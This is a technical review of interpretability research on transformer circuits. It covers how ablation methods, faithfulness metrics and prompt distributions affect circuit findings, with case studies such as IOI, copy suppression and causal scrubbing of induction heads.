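Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether different circuits mean different mechanisms by changing the words in a task but not the task itself. In their copying task, the prompt contains five random words, then a sixth, then ten distractors, and then the first five again. The model should then produce the sixth word. Four conditions each used words from a different frequency band, based on the model's training text, and a fifth used a natural mixture of the four. They ran ACDC on three datasets per condition in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

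At first the circuits looked specialised. Two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands (0.385 against 0.366 in the largest model). This difference appeared in all five models and was too consistent to be noise. Larger models also seemed more specialised, because the share of edges found in all five conditions fell from 66% in the smallest model to 15% in the largest.

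To see whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with only the edges found in all five conditions, then added the edges found in just one band and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others. In the largest model, the extra edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and 73 on the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. So edges found only with rare words helped almost as much with common words.

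Other edges could serve the same function as these. In the four larger models, adding the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the gap between the shared core and the full circuit. Apparently the network has several routes for the same copying mechanism, as the tiny XOR networks did, and small differences between datasets determine which routes ACDC keeps.

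The researchers also tested this without the circuits, by inserting the model's internal state at the final position of one prompt into a run on another. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, and that rate hardly depended on whether the two prompts came from the same band.

In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on more common words, but circuits found with more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. This asymmetry looks like specialisation, but Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to circuit size because the circuits for rarer words were larger and included most of the edges in the circuits for more common words. A second set of 75 circuits, for subject-verb agreement, supports this explanation. In that set, the circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of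 the five models.

A band's own edges also had a small advantage, of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. This advantage disappeared or stopped being statistically significant when the researchers changed the type of ablation, but some of the alternative ablations left the models barely able to do the task, so the researchers could have missed a weak specialisation. They could also have missed specialisation in which two bands use the same edge at different token positions, because the search made a single decision about each edge for the whole prompt.

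### A case with two mechanisms

These results would mean little if the tests always indicated a single mechanism, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task that requires two. The first token of the prompt is a cue for the model either to copy a token from earlier in the prompt or to ignore the rest of the context and answer from a table it memorised in training.

The researchers trained ten small transformers, and seven learned both rules. In six of the seven, removing the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not recall of the memorised answers, and removing the MLP blocks after that layer did the reverse. The researchers therefore knew, before they searched for circuits, that these six models had two mechanisms in different components.

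The tests distinguished the mechanisms in all six cases. Circuits found on repeated datasets for one rule had an average overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. More importantly, edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other at all. By contrast, edges from one word-frequency band had given the other bands 81% to 97% of the benefit they gave their own.

This was an easy case, because one mechanism depended on attention and the other on MLP blocks. Two mechanisms that use different features of the same head would be much harder to separate. Still, this case shows that the lack of a clear difference between rare and common words wasn't simply a failure of the tests.

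### Keeping components or keeping edges

The way researchers run a circuit can also hide differences between tasks. Suppose a head has 100 outgoing edges and the search selects three. Edge-level evaluation keeps those three and replaces the values on the other 97. Source-level evaluation keeps all 100 because the head is the source of at least one selected edge.

In the largest Pythia model, the edges common to all five conditions scored about 12% at edge level and 97% at source level. The difference was smaller in the other models, but always at least 22 percentage points. Nearly all of the apparent success in the largest model therefore came from connections the search hadn't selected.

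A source-level score shows that a set of heads and blocks is enough for the task if information can pass freely between them. But it doesn't show which connections matter, and it can make two circuits look interchangeable when they use the same heads in different ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend reporting the edge-level score and treating the source-level score as an upper bound.

### Evidence for reusable parts

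Circuits for different tasks can share parts because the same operation is useful in more than one task. Some of the best-known evidence comes from 2024, when Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick compared the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. Li and Subramani report that in this comparison, 78% of the attention heads were in both circuits. Both tasks involve picking an item from the context and repeating it, so a shared copying mechanism is a natural explanation.

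The 78% figure alone can't establish this explanation. Li and Subramani found large overlaps even between addition and science questions, which have no obvious algorithm in common. Their overlaps were mostly MLP blocks, though, and overlap among attention heads may be more informative. Bayat Makou and colleagues object that the comparison behind the 78% figure used whole heads and only one search per task. A useful test would check whether the shared heads do the same thing in both tasks and whether they matter less for unrelated tasks.

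In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) chose tasks whose relations were known in advance. They trained a 58-million-parameter transformer on ten string-editing operations, such as copying a string, reversing it, repeating it or swapping its first and last symbols. They then learned a mask over individual activations for each operation. The masks for repeating a string, swapping its first and last symbols, and doubling its last symbol also did well at plain copying. One would expect this if the circuits shared reusable parts, since each of these operations involves copying most of the string.

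Mondorf and colleagues also report that circuits can be combined with set operations to perform tasks beyond those of the original circuits. A union, for example, keeps every unit that belongs to either circuit. Suppose one circuit reverses a string and another doubles its last symbol. If their union could do both in sequence, that would suggest that the circuits fit together like subroutines.

Successful combinations are stronger evidence of composition than overlap is, but they need a control. The union of two circuits is larger than either one, and adding units brings any circuit closer to the full model, which can already do the combined task. The control should add an equally large circuit for an unrelated operation. The model was also trained only on these ten operations and combinations of them, which favours reusable parts unusually strongly. A language model trained on web text might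 not be organised this way.

### Shared and separate at the same time

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found much more separation than Li and Subramani did. They used EAP-IG on ten tasks in five language models with up to 8 billion parameters, but selected edges instead of whole components, usually the top 2.5%. They then kept one task's edges, replaced the values on all other edges with values from a corrupted prompt, and tested the model on a different task.

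The circuits grouped mostly by the ability a task required, not by the symbols in the prompt. Calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" gave similar circuits, but the same expression gave different circuits when the task was to spell it out instead of calculate it. Circuits for arithmetic and for linguistic tasks such as subject-verb agreement overlapped little and mostly couldn't do each other's tasks.

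The researchers also compared two tasks whose circuits seemed most likely to overlap. One task was to say which part of an expression such as "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first, and the other was to find the most deeply nested phrase in a short sentence and name its main word. Both require grouping symbols into a hierarchy, but neither task's circuit worked well on the other task.

These findings are compatible with Li and Subramani's, because one experiment removed a circuit and the other kept only that circuit. Suppose arithmetic needs components X and Y, and agreement needs X and Z. Removing the agreement circuit breaks arithmetic because X is gone, so the circuits look shared. Keeping only the agreement circuit also breaks arithmetic, but because Y is gone, so the circuits look separate. Both results are correct, because the circuits partly overlap.

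Kisako and colleagues also warn that low overlap need not mean independence, since a few shared edges may account for much of the performance on several tasks. For instance, in Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for spelling out an expression could do arithmetic reasonably well when it contained a fixed 2.5% of the edges. In Qwen3-8B, such transfer was lower when the researchers used the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.85, possibly because the fixed-size circuits for easy tasks contained unnecessary edges.

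For someone who wants to edit a model, the removal test matters more, because changing a whole weight matrix to correct one fact may affect every task that uses the matrix. Li and Subramani note that their results apply less directly to methods that adjust a single direction in the model's activations, since these leave the rest of the component unchanged.

### Networks trained to be modular

Researchers can also encourage modularity during training by penalising connections between groups of neurons, or by forcing most weights to be zero, as in weight-sparse transformers.

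The small circuits in such networks show that a network can do some tasks in a modular way, but not that ordinary networks do. If anything, they suggest that ordinary networks don't, because the extra penalty would have changed little if ordinary training already produced the most modular arrangement available. A mechanism found in a modular network is a reasonable hypothesis about an ordinary network that does the same task, but researchers still have to test it there, because the penalty may have favoured a different algorithm.

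Modular networks are more useful for checking methods. If a search can't separate two tasks in a network built to keep them apart, its failure to separate them in an ordinary network is very weak evidence that they share a circuit there. The two-rule transformers served the same purpose, although they were trained without a penalty on connections. Researchers have to verify the separation first, because one of the seven models that learned both rules failed the check even though the rules were unrelated.

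## How much of a chosen task does a circuit explain?

The choice of test can affect whether two circuits look separate or shared, and it also affects what percentage of a task a single circuit appears to explain. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for their indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports scores from below 0% to above 100% for the same circuit, using several other reasonable methods.

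### Six choices in an ablation

Miller and colleagues list six choices that researchers make when they ablate part of a model to score a circuit:

- how finely to divide the model, for instance into heads or single neurons
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output
- which values to put in place of the originals
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
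- whether to noise a normal run or denoise a corrupted one
- whether to ablate the circuit itself or everything outside it

They compared seven published papers, and no two had made the same six choices.

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit's connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the scores rose substantially. The median score was well over 100% when they ablated edges at the token positions the circuit specifies, which is troubling because this version of the test matches the original claim most closely. Ablating at every position lowered the scores. Using outputs from a single corrupted prompt instead of averages also lowered them, although for edges this difference wasn't statistically significant. Averaging over more prompts raised the scores.

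There is often no correct choice of ablation, because the ablation partly determines what the task is. If the ablation sets activations outside the circuit to zero, the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit has to include whatever makes the model expect a name. If it instead replaces them with their averages over similar sentences, the circuit only has to pick the right name.

A tiny transformer compiled from a program shows this more exactly. At each position, it computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Patching in the edge's value from another prompt therefore changes nothing, so a circuit tested by patching can leave the edge out. Zero ablation sets the value to zero and destroys the information, so a circuit tested that way needs the edge. Conmy and colleagues had tested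 three search methods against the circuit that zero ablation requires, although the methods used or approximated patching, and they seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the circuit that patching requires and made all three methods work on edges, each method recovered the correct circuit perfectly, both here and in a second compiled program.

The ablation also changes the score of an empty circuit. Miller and colleagues tested the circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays, from the *Fact Finding* posts. When they replaced everything with averages, the model scored about 33%, the same as guessing. When they instead used values from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, it scored 0%, because those values point to a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% when they used such values for the ablation. The original work aimed to locate the recall, not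 to find a complete circuit, so this result doesn't refute it, but a reader who saw only the circuit's 0% would draw the wrong conclusion.

### Averages over prompts

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on every prompt, while a circuit has a difference of 6 on half of the prompts and 2 on the other half. The circuit's faithfulness is 150% on the first half and 50% on the second. Its average faithfulness is 100%, even though it is off by 50% on every prompt. Averaging the absolute errors instead would give 50%.

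The IOI circuit has a milder version of this problem. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the prompts could span as much as 50 percentage points, and that a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. The circuit also did better on sentences that name the giver first ("John and Mary went to the store, John gave") than on those that name the recipient first, so the average depends on the mix of templates in the dataset.

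The score is a ratio, so it can reach the tens of thousands when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. The result therefore depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit difference is 5 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 4 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 540%. Wang and colleagues took the averages first. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures for the IOI circuit when they computed the percentages first.

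### The worst prompts

For some purposes, a circuit's worst failures matter more than its average performance. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the worst failures of three published circuits. Two were the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small. The third, in a four-layer model without MLP blocks, predicts which of a function's parameters its Python documentation (docstring) should describe next.

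The measure used was the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's. It is zero when the two give every token the same probability, and it grows as the circuit gives less probability to tokens that have a high probability under the model. If the model gave one token a probability of 100%, a divergence of 0.59 nats would mean the circuit gave that token about 55%, and 8.83 nats would mean about 0.015%.

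The researchers ran two experiments, each using a million pairs of normal and corrupted prompts per circuit. In the first, they paired each of 1,000 normal prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, so a sentence about a necklace in a restaurant might get replacement values from one about a drink in a garden. In the second, they matched the prompts as the original datasets did, so the prompts in each IOI pair differed only in the names.

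| Circuit | Matched: average | Matched: worst | Free: average | Free: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |
| IOI | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend free pairing on the grounds that the published explanation of the IOI circuit mentions only names, so the object and the place shouldn't matter. But the circuit's original score compared only two names, while KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary. In the worst case, Sean gives a basketball to someone after he and Tiffany go to a house. The model predicts "Tiffany", but the circuit's top three tokens are "them", "the" and "Daniel", a name from the corrupted prompt. The circuit may still prefer "Tiffany" to "Sean", which is all the logit difference measures.

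This defence doesn't work for the matched prompts. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The model predicts "Stephen" and the circuit predicts "Jacob", so the circuit fails at the task it is supposed to explain. Such failures are uncommon, since half of the matched pairs had a divergence of 0.42 or less and only 1% were above 2.49.

The circuit did especially badly on sentences about kisses and necklaces, and the researchers suspect that components outside the circuit respond to romantic objects. This explanation is tentative because the data contained only eight objects, and four of the ten worst cases with free pairing involved a basketball.

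The greater-than circuit was much more reliable. With free pairing, it did worst when the input had a year late in its century, such as 1694, which leaves few valid endings, and the replacement values came from a year ending in 01, which allows almost any ending. Even in its ten worst cases, the circuit's top answer matched the model's.

A sample cannot show how bad the worst case is, because an untested prompt may be worse. Researchers can still use one to put an upper bound on the 95th percentile of the divergences. If they draw 1,282 independent cases, there is a 95% probability that the sample's 96th percentile is at least as high as the true 95th percentile. The calculation uses only the binomial distribution and requires no assumption about how the divergences are distributed.

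### Statistical tests of six circuits

A percentage also doesn't show whether a circuit is unusually good for its size. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. They ran these tests on the IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits, an induction circuit that continues repeated sequences in a two-layer model, and two circuits in transformers compiled from programs.

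Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- *Equivalence.* The circuit and the full model should each score higher on about half of the prompts. The researchers allowed the circuit's share to be anywhere from 40% to 60%.
- *Independence.* Once researchers remove the circuit, the rest of the model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score. The researchers measured how strongly the two sets of scores depend on each other, then shuffled one set many times to see how much dependence arises by chance.
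- *Minimality.* Removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. The researchers added random paths to the circuit, removed edges from those paths, and used the resulting changes for comparison. An edge is unnecessary if the data show that its effect doesn't exceed at least 90% of the changes from random edges.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
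| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues' docstring result is unclear. They count the circuit as minimal in their main results, but report in an appendix that less than half of its edges had a significant effect. They could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

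None of the circuits found in trained models passed the equivalence test. The IOI circuit came closest, scoring higher than the full model on 24% of prompts, compared with 10% for docstring, 7% for greater-than and 3% for induction. But the test measures only how often a circuit outscores the model, not by how much. A circuit that always scores slightly lower than the model fails, while one that scores 150% on half of the prompts and 50% on the rest passes perfectly. This may be why the greater-than circuit did badly on this test but well on the worst-case tests.

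Passing the ideal tests is also weaker evidence than it seems. Each test assumes that the circuit is ideal unless the data show otherwise, so a bad circuit can pass when there is too little data. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often this would happen in the equivalence and independence tests.

A circuit can fail these strict tests and still be far better than a random one, so the researchers added two flexible tests in which it has to beat random circuits. They built each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it reached a chosen size. To pass the *sufficiency* test, a published circuit must be more faithful than at least 90% of the random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits passed against random circuits with 30% of the edges.

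Outperforming a random circuit with 90% of the edges is less impressive than it sounds, because the random circuit, though much larger, can fail for lack of one essential edge. If a task needs 20 particular edges and a random circuit includes each with 90% probability, it will include all 20 only 12% of the time. The result is good evidence that the published circuits contain essential edges, but it doesn't show that every edge in them is essential.

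In the *partial necessity* test, removing the circuit should do more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random edges came from outside the circuit, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole model. For greater-than and IOI, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found for IOI. This happened when the researchers replaced the removed parts with values from a corrupted prompt, but not when they replaced them with zeros. Replacing everything with corrupted values gives the model's answer to the corrupted prompt, whereas replacing only the circuit leaves components working from two different prompts, which can push the output further from the original answer.

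### One circuit for two tasks

A circuit could pass all of these tests and still combine several mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately created such cases by running a circuit search on a mixture of two tasks.

They used four tasks: IOI, two-number addition, sequence completion, and entity binding. In sequence completion, the model continues a repeated list of words. In entity binding, it reads, for example, that the medicine is in box D and the rose is in box C, and then has to say what box D contains. For each pair of tasks, they found three circuits, using 600 prompts for each: one from the first task, one from the second, and one from an even mix of the two. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges. They then measured each circuit's faithfulness on 200 new prompts from each task.

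The table shows four of the pairs, with edges scored by averaged gradients (EAP-IG). Each cell lists faithfulness on task A, then on task B.

| Model | Task A | Task B | A's circuit | B's circuit | Mixed circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Addition | Entity binding | 0.92, −0.17 | 0.12, 0.60 | 0.92, 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Entity binding | Sequence completion | 0.60, 0.02 | −0.12, 0.74 | 0.79, 0.81 |
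| Llama-3.1-8B | IOI | Sequence completion | 1.06, 0.50 | 0.27, 0.74 | 0.94, 0.78 |
| GPT-2 small | IOI | Sequence completion | 0.63, 0.24 | −0.47, 0.60 | 0.63, 0.63 |

The addition circuit is useless for entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit is nearly useless for addition, but the mixed circuit does each task about as well as the circuit specific to that task. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's scores would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

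In the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding, the search mostly combined the two tasks' separate circuits, which suggests where the scores come from. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

The search averages each edge's score over all prompts, so it can drop an edge that matters for only a few of them. Suppose edge X scores 1 on addition prompts and 0 on the others, while edge Y does the reverse. In an even mixture, both average 0.5 and rank above an edge that scores 0.2 everywhere. If only a tenth of the prompts used Y, it would average 0.1 and might be dropped. Overall faithfulness could still be around 90%, even if the circuit failed completely on that tenth.

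The separation between tasks isn't always this clear. Across ten combinations of model and task pair, the mixed circuit always scored at least 0.46 on both tasks, but one task's circuit scored 0.30 or higher on the other task in 7 of 20 cases. The result also depends somewhat on the search method. With a cruder gradient estimate, seven of nine pairs showed the same pattern. In one of the two exceptions, addition and entity binding in Llama, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. The pattern held in GPT-2 small when Rai and colleagues measured each edge's effect directly by ablation.

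### Variants of one task

Researchers rarely mix two tasks on purpose, but a single task may contain several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 versions of their four tasks, changing the complexity, the wording or the kind of name. For example, IOI sentences could have three people instead of two, or "Person X" instead of "Mary". For pairs of versions that differed in one respect, they tested whether each version's circuit worked on the other.

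For versions i and j, the loss from using the wrong circuit is

loss = faithfulness of j's own circuit on j − faithfulness of i's circuit on j

They counted a transfer as a failure if this loss was larger than the variation they got by resampling the test prompts.

| Task | Both directions | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
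| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs (32%) transferred in both directions. Most of the pairs, 101, came from entity binding, so the total mostly reflects that task. Excluding entity binding, 15 of 35 pairs transferred both ways. The threshold identifies losses too large to be noise, so some losses that exceed it may still be small.

A circuit found on one part of a task can be much less faithful on another. In Qwen2.5-7B, the entity-binding circuit for questions about the first of eight items had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Edge overlap between the circuits for different positions also fell as the positions got further apart.

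The seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction are the best evidence of different mechanisms. One-way transfer, the most common result, is ambiguous because one mechanism may contain the other. In Llama, for instance, a circuit for sums of three numbers also explained sums of two, but a circuit for sums of two didn't explain sums of three. The circuits differ in what they include, but this doesn't mean the model adds in two unrelated ways.

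Some versions of a task may also be different tasks. The passive version of IOI ends "John was given a drink by", and the answer is "Mary", who is the giver rather than the indirect object. The rule of choosing the name that occurs once still works, so the passive version is the same task if researchers define IOI by that rule, but not if they define it by its grammar.

### Grouping prompts before the search

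Rai and colleagues' remedy is to divide the prompts into groups before looking for circuits. For each prompt, they score every edge and keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total size of the scores. They compress each prompt's set of important edges to 20 numbers and use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar sets. They then run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

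When the dataset mixed tasks, each group contained prompts from only one task, although the algorithm had no task labels. In GPT-2 small, a mixture of IOI and sequence-completion prompts produced four IOI groups and three sequence-completion groups. Circuits from the IOI groups explained only IOI prompts, and circuits from the sequence-completion groups explained only sequence-completion prompts. As a control, the researchers divided the same prompts into random groups, and each circuit from these groups worked about equally well on both tasks.

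Finding seven groups doesn't show that there are seven mechanisms, since the sequence-completion groups mixed several versions of the task and the IOI groups only partly matched the versions. In the experiments on single tasks, the researchers set the number of groups to match the versions they had written, because automatic selection produced too many.

The results within a task were also less clear. For the seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction, grouping prompts by attribution separated the two versions well. All of the IOI prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into groups that one version dominated. But the circuits clearly explained different versions in only four of the seven pairs, and random groups produced a similar boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, grouping by attribution wasn't consistently better than random grouping.

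Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses, which seems right. If two prompts have similar lists of edges, the scoring method scored the edges similarly for both, and any errors in the scores carry over to the groups. Prompts with different lists may still use the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that edges specific to rare words worked almost as well for common words. A stronger test is whether one group's circuit fails on another group's prompts when circuits from random groups don't.

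Coverage is also harder to define when a task has several circuits, because researchers have to decide which one applies to a new prompt. If they try all of them and count the best score, coverage will tend to rise with the number of circuits, even if the groups of prompts are meaningless. A fair test would choose the circuit before looking at its score, but Rai and colleagues leave open how to choose it.

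### Reading a faithfulness figure as coverage

The 87% figure for the IOI circuit is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt distribution (15 templates), the circuit's size (26 heads) and the ablation method (replacing the other heads' outputs with averages while leaving the MLP blocks running). Even with these details, the transfer experiments give good reason not to apply the figure to IOI sentences outside the templates.

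The figure also doesn't show how much the score varies across prompts. The most useful addition would be the share of prompts on which the circuit comes within a stated distance of the model, such as 10%, because that is closer to what people mean by explaining a share of a task. This share would be zero for the circuit that alternates between 150% and 50%. A high percentile of the error would show how bad the failures get, and separate scores for each template or version would show whether the failures are concentrated in one part of the task.

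A circuit's size matters because researchers can usually raise a low faithfulness score by adding components. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* reports a faithfulness of 0.07 for one circuit in a Gemma model, and suggests that the full mechanism needs many more features. Adding features by lowering the inclusion threshold moved faithfulness towards 1, but slowly and with reversals. A curve of faithfulness against circuit size is therefore more informative than a score at a single size.

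Comparing a circuit with random circuits of the same size shows how much of its score a random choice of components would get. The random circuits should have the same number of each kind of component and be tested with the same ablation on the same prompts. If a circuit with half of a model's edges scores 0.90 and random circuits of that size average 0.85, the choice of edges adds only 0.05. If the random circuits average 0.10, the score of 0.90 is strong evidence that the search found edges the task depends on.

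## How much of a component's work on ordinary text has been explained?

A comparison with random circuits can show that a circuit's heads matter for its task, but the same heads also run on all the other text the model processes. Component coverage is the share of a component's effect on ordinary text that has been explained. To measure it, researchers state what the component does, ablate everything else it does, and check how much of the effect remains.

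### A head that suppresses repeats

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) made this measurement in *Copy Suppression* for L10H7, a head near the end of GPT-2 small. It is one of the IOI circuit's two negative name movers, which lower the logit of the right answer. McDougall and colleagues argue that this is an instance of a more general behavior they call copy suppression. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it is already in the text. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In an IOI prompt, the name movers predict "Mary", which is also already in the text, so L10H7 lowers its logit too.

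L10H7 does the same thing on inputs without names. When a sequence of random tokens repeats, it lowers the logit of the token that comes next in the repetition more than any other head in the model does.

The researchers studied what the head does on ordinary text using OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head had the most effect, which account for half of its benefit to the model. In 80% of the sample, the head was suppressing a copy. They counted a case as copy suppression if the same token from the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions when the head received its input, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

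That leaves out the other 95% of predictions, where the head does less. To cover all of them, the researchers designed an ablation that keeps only copy suppression:

1. At each position, rank the earlier tokens by how strongly the model is already predicting them. Keep what the head reads from the top 5% and replace the rest with averages.
2. From what is left, keep only the part that lowers the logit of the token the head is reading from.
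3. Measure how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones, using KL divergence averaged over OpenWebText. Call this D₁.
4. Replace the head's whole direct contribution to the logits with its average and measure again. Call this D₂.

The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is then

effect explained = 1 − D₁ / D₂

Copy suppression explains a reported 76.9% of the effect of ablating the head. For comparison, the figure would be 77% if ablating the head moved the predictions by 0.100 nats and the restricted version moved them by 0.023. Restricting only what the head reads preserves 95.2% of the effect, and restricting only what it writes preserves 81.1%. In the 1% of predictions where the head matters most, copy suppression explains 88.1% of the effect.

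All of these figures concern L10H7's direct effect on the logits. McDougall and colleagues found that most of the head's effect on the loss is direct. Its effects through later components are harder to measure, partly because the model's other main negative head suppresses copies more when L10H7 is missing.

### How firm is the 76.9%?

The figure depends on the metric. McDougall and colleagues also measured how much of the head's effect on the loss is preserved in the restricted version, and got 82% for the net change and 45% for the absolute change. The two differ because L10H7 worsens the model's predictions almost as often as it improves them, so errors can cancel in the net figure. A circuit's errors on different prompts can cancel in its average faithfulness in the same way.

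McDougall and colleagues also applied the ablation to the other heads in the last three layers. None scored as high as L10H7, but many scored above 50%. Either those heads do some copy suppression too, or the ablation preserves much of almost any head's effect. If the second is true, 76.9% should be compared with something like 50%, not with zero.

The test also doesn't require the description to predict how strongly the head responds. It limits which tokens the head can attend to, but uses the head's original attention to those tokens. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain when copy suppression activates or how strongly. In a stricter test, they recalculated the head's attention to each token using only how strongly the model was predicting that token. This preserved just 25% of the effect, even though they didn't restrict the head's output. The figure rose to 61%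 when they allowed for related words and fitted two adjustable numbers for every token in the vocabulary.

Much of the remainder may be a looser form of copy suppression. The head often suppresses words related to the one it attends to, such as "prison" after "prisons". In the stricter test, the researchers examined the 57 cases out of 6,000 where the predictions moved by at least 0.1 nats. In 39 of them, the head attended most to a capitalised word, which suggested that the test missed copy suppression of proper nouns. This seems plausible, but the researchers did not identify part of the input that controls the head's attention, so the head could have another role that depends on that input.

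### Causal scrubbing

McDougall and colleagues had to design an ablation for one particular head. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) sets out a general procedure for turning a hypothesis about a network into an ablation. Any hypothesis about what matters also implies that some activations don't, so swapping those for activations from other inputs should leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The procedure goes as follows:

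1. Rewrite the network, without changing its output, so that everything the hypothesis distinguishes is a separate part. For an attention head, this can mean separating the inputs to its query, key and value.
2. For each part, list the inputs that matter according to the hypothesis.
3. Run the model on a text, but compute all the other inputs from a different text. If the hypothesis is that only one property of an input matters, choose a replacement that shares the property.
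4. Compare the loss with the original model's.

Redwood tested the standard explanation of induction heads this way in *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. The model had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP blocks, and two heads in the second layer did induction. Suppose the text contains "Mr. Dursley", with the name split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and the model is now processing the end of "Mrs. Durs". According to the standard explanation, a previous token head has recorded at "ley" that the token before it was "urs". The induction head attends to "ley" because of that record and copies it to the output.

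This makes three claims about the induction heads. Their queries depend only on the current token, their keys only on the previous token head, and their values only on the token they copy. To define zero, the researchers fed the induction heads an unrelated text, which raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. They then computed

loss recovered = (0.213 − loss after scrubbing) / (0.213 − 0.160)

Testing the claims separately recovered 51% for queries, 79% for keys and 90% for values, but testing them together recovered only 35%. The researchers then revised the explanation several times.

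| What the induction heads may use | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Only the inputs in the standard explanation | 35% |
| Also the average effect of all first-layer heads on the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Also, for queries and keys, the token before those two | 76% |
| Also the complete output of four first-layer heads | 91% |
| As in the 76% version, but treating three first-layer heads as if they always attended to the current token when forming queries | 86% |
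| Also whether the previous token head is in a typical or an unusual context | 89% |

The version that recovers 91% is the least informative of the last three, because it lets four heads run normally without explaining what they do. A hypothesis that made no claims would recover 100%. The researchers therefore gave up a few percentage points for a version that specifies what three of the heads contribute. They regained some of those points by adding a rule about where the previous token head behaves unusually, such as after "a", "an" and certain quotation marks. They describe this rule as clearly somewhat wrong, though it could easily be improved.

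The researchers used text from OpenWebText but tested only predictions that follow certain tokens. They chose tokens for which a simple induction rule, on average, predicted the next token better than word-pair frequencies alone. They report that the explanations recover less of the loss when the test includes all tokens. The 89% therefore measures coverage where induction is likely to help, and the researchers suspect that the heads also do other things.

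### What counts as zero

"Loss recovered" also depends on how much damage the baseline ablation does. The next table keeps the other losses from Redwood's experiment but varies the baseline loss, which counts as zero recovery. Only the baseline of 0.213 comes from the experiment.

| Loss that counts as zero | Standard explanation (loss 0.194) | Final explanation (loss 0.166) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.190 | −15% | 81% |
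| 0.213 | 35% | 89% |
| 0.300 | 75% | 96% |

The model and the explanations are the same in every row. If the baseline had been destructive enough, the standard explanation would have looked successful, and the researchers might never have discovered that the heads match on several tokens instead of one. Zero ablation often does more damage than replacing activations with averages or with values from another text, so it tends to inflate the percentage explained.

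An explanation can recover a high percentage of the loss even when the scrubbed model predicts worse than a constant guess. In another causal scrubbing experiment, a model classified strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced, and 26% of the strings were balanced. One explanation recovered 72% of the loss but left the model with a loss of 1.22. Always giving a 26% chance of balance, regardless of the string, would have achieved 0.573. The original model was very confident, so mixing its inputs made it confidently wrong, which set a very high loss as the 0% point. (If the original loss was close to zero, the figures imply that this point was about 4.4.) The explanation could still have preserved useful information about which strings were balanced, but the 72% doesn't mean that the scrubbed model did most of the task.

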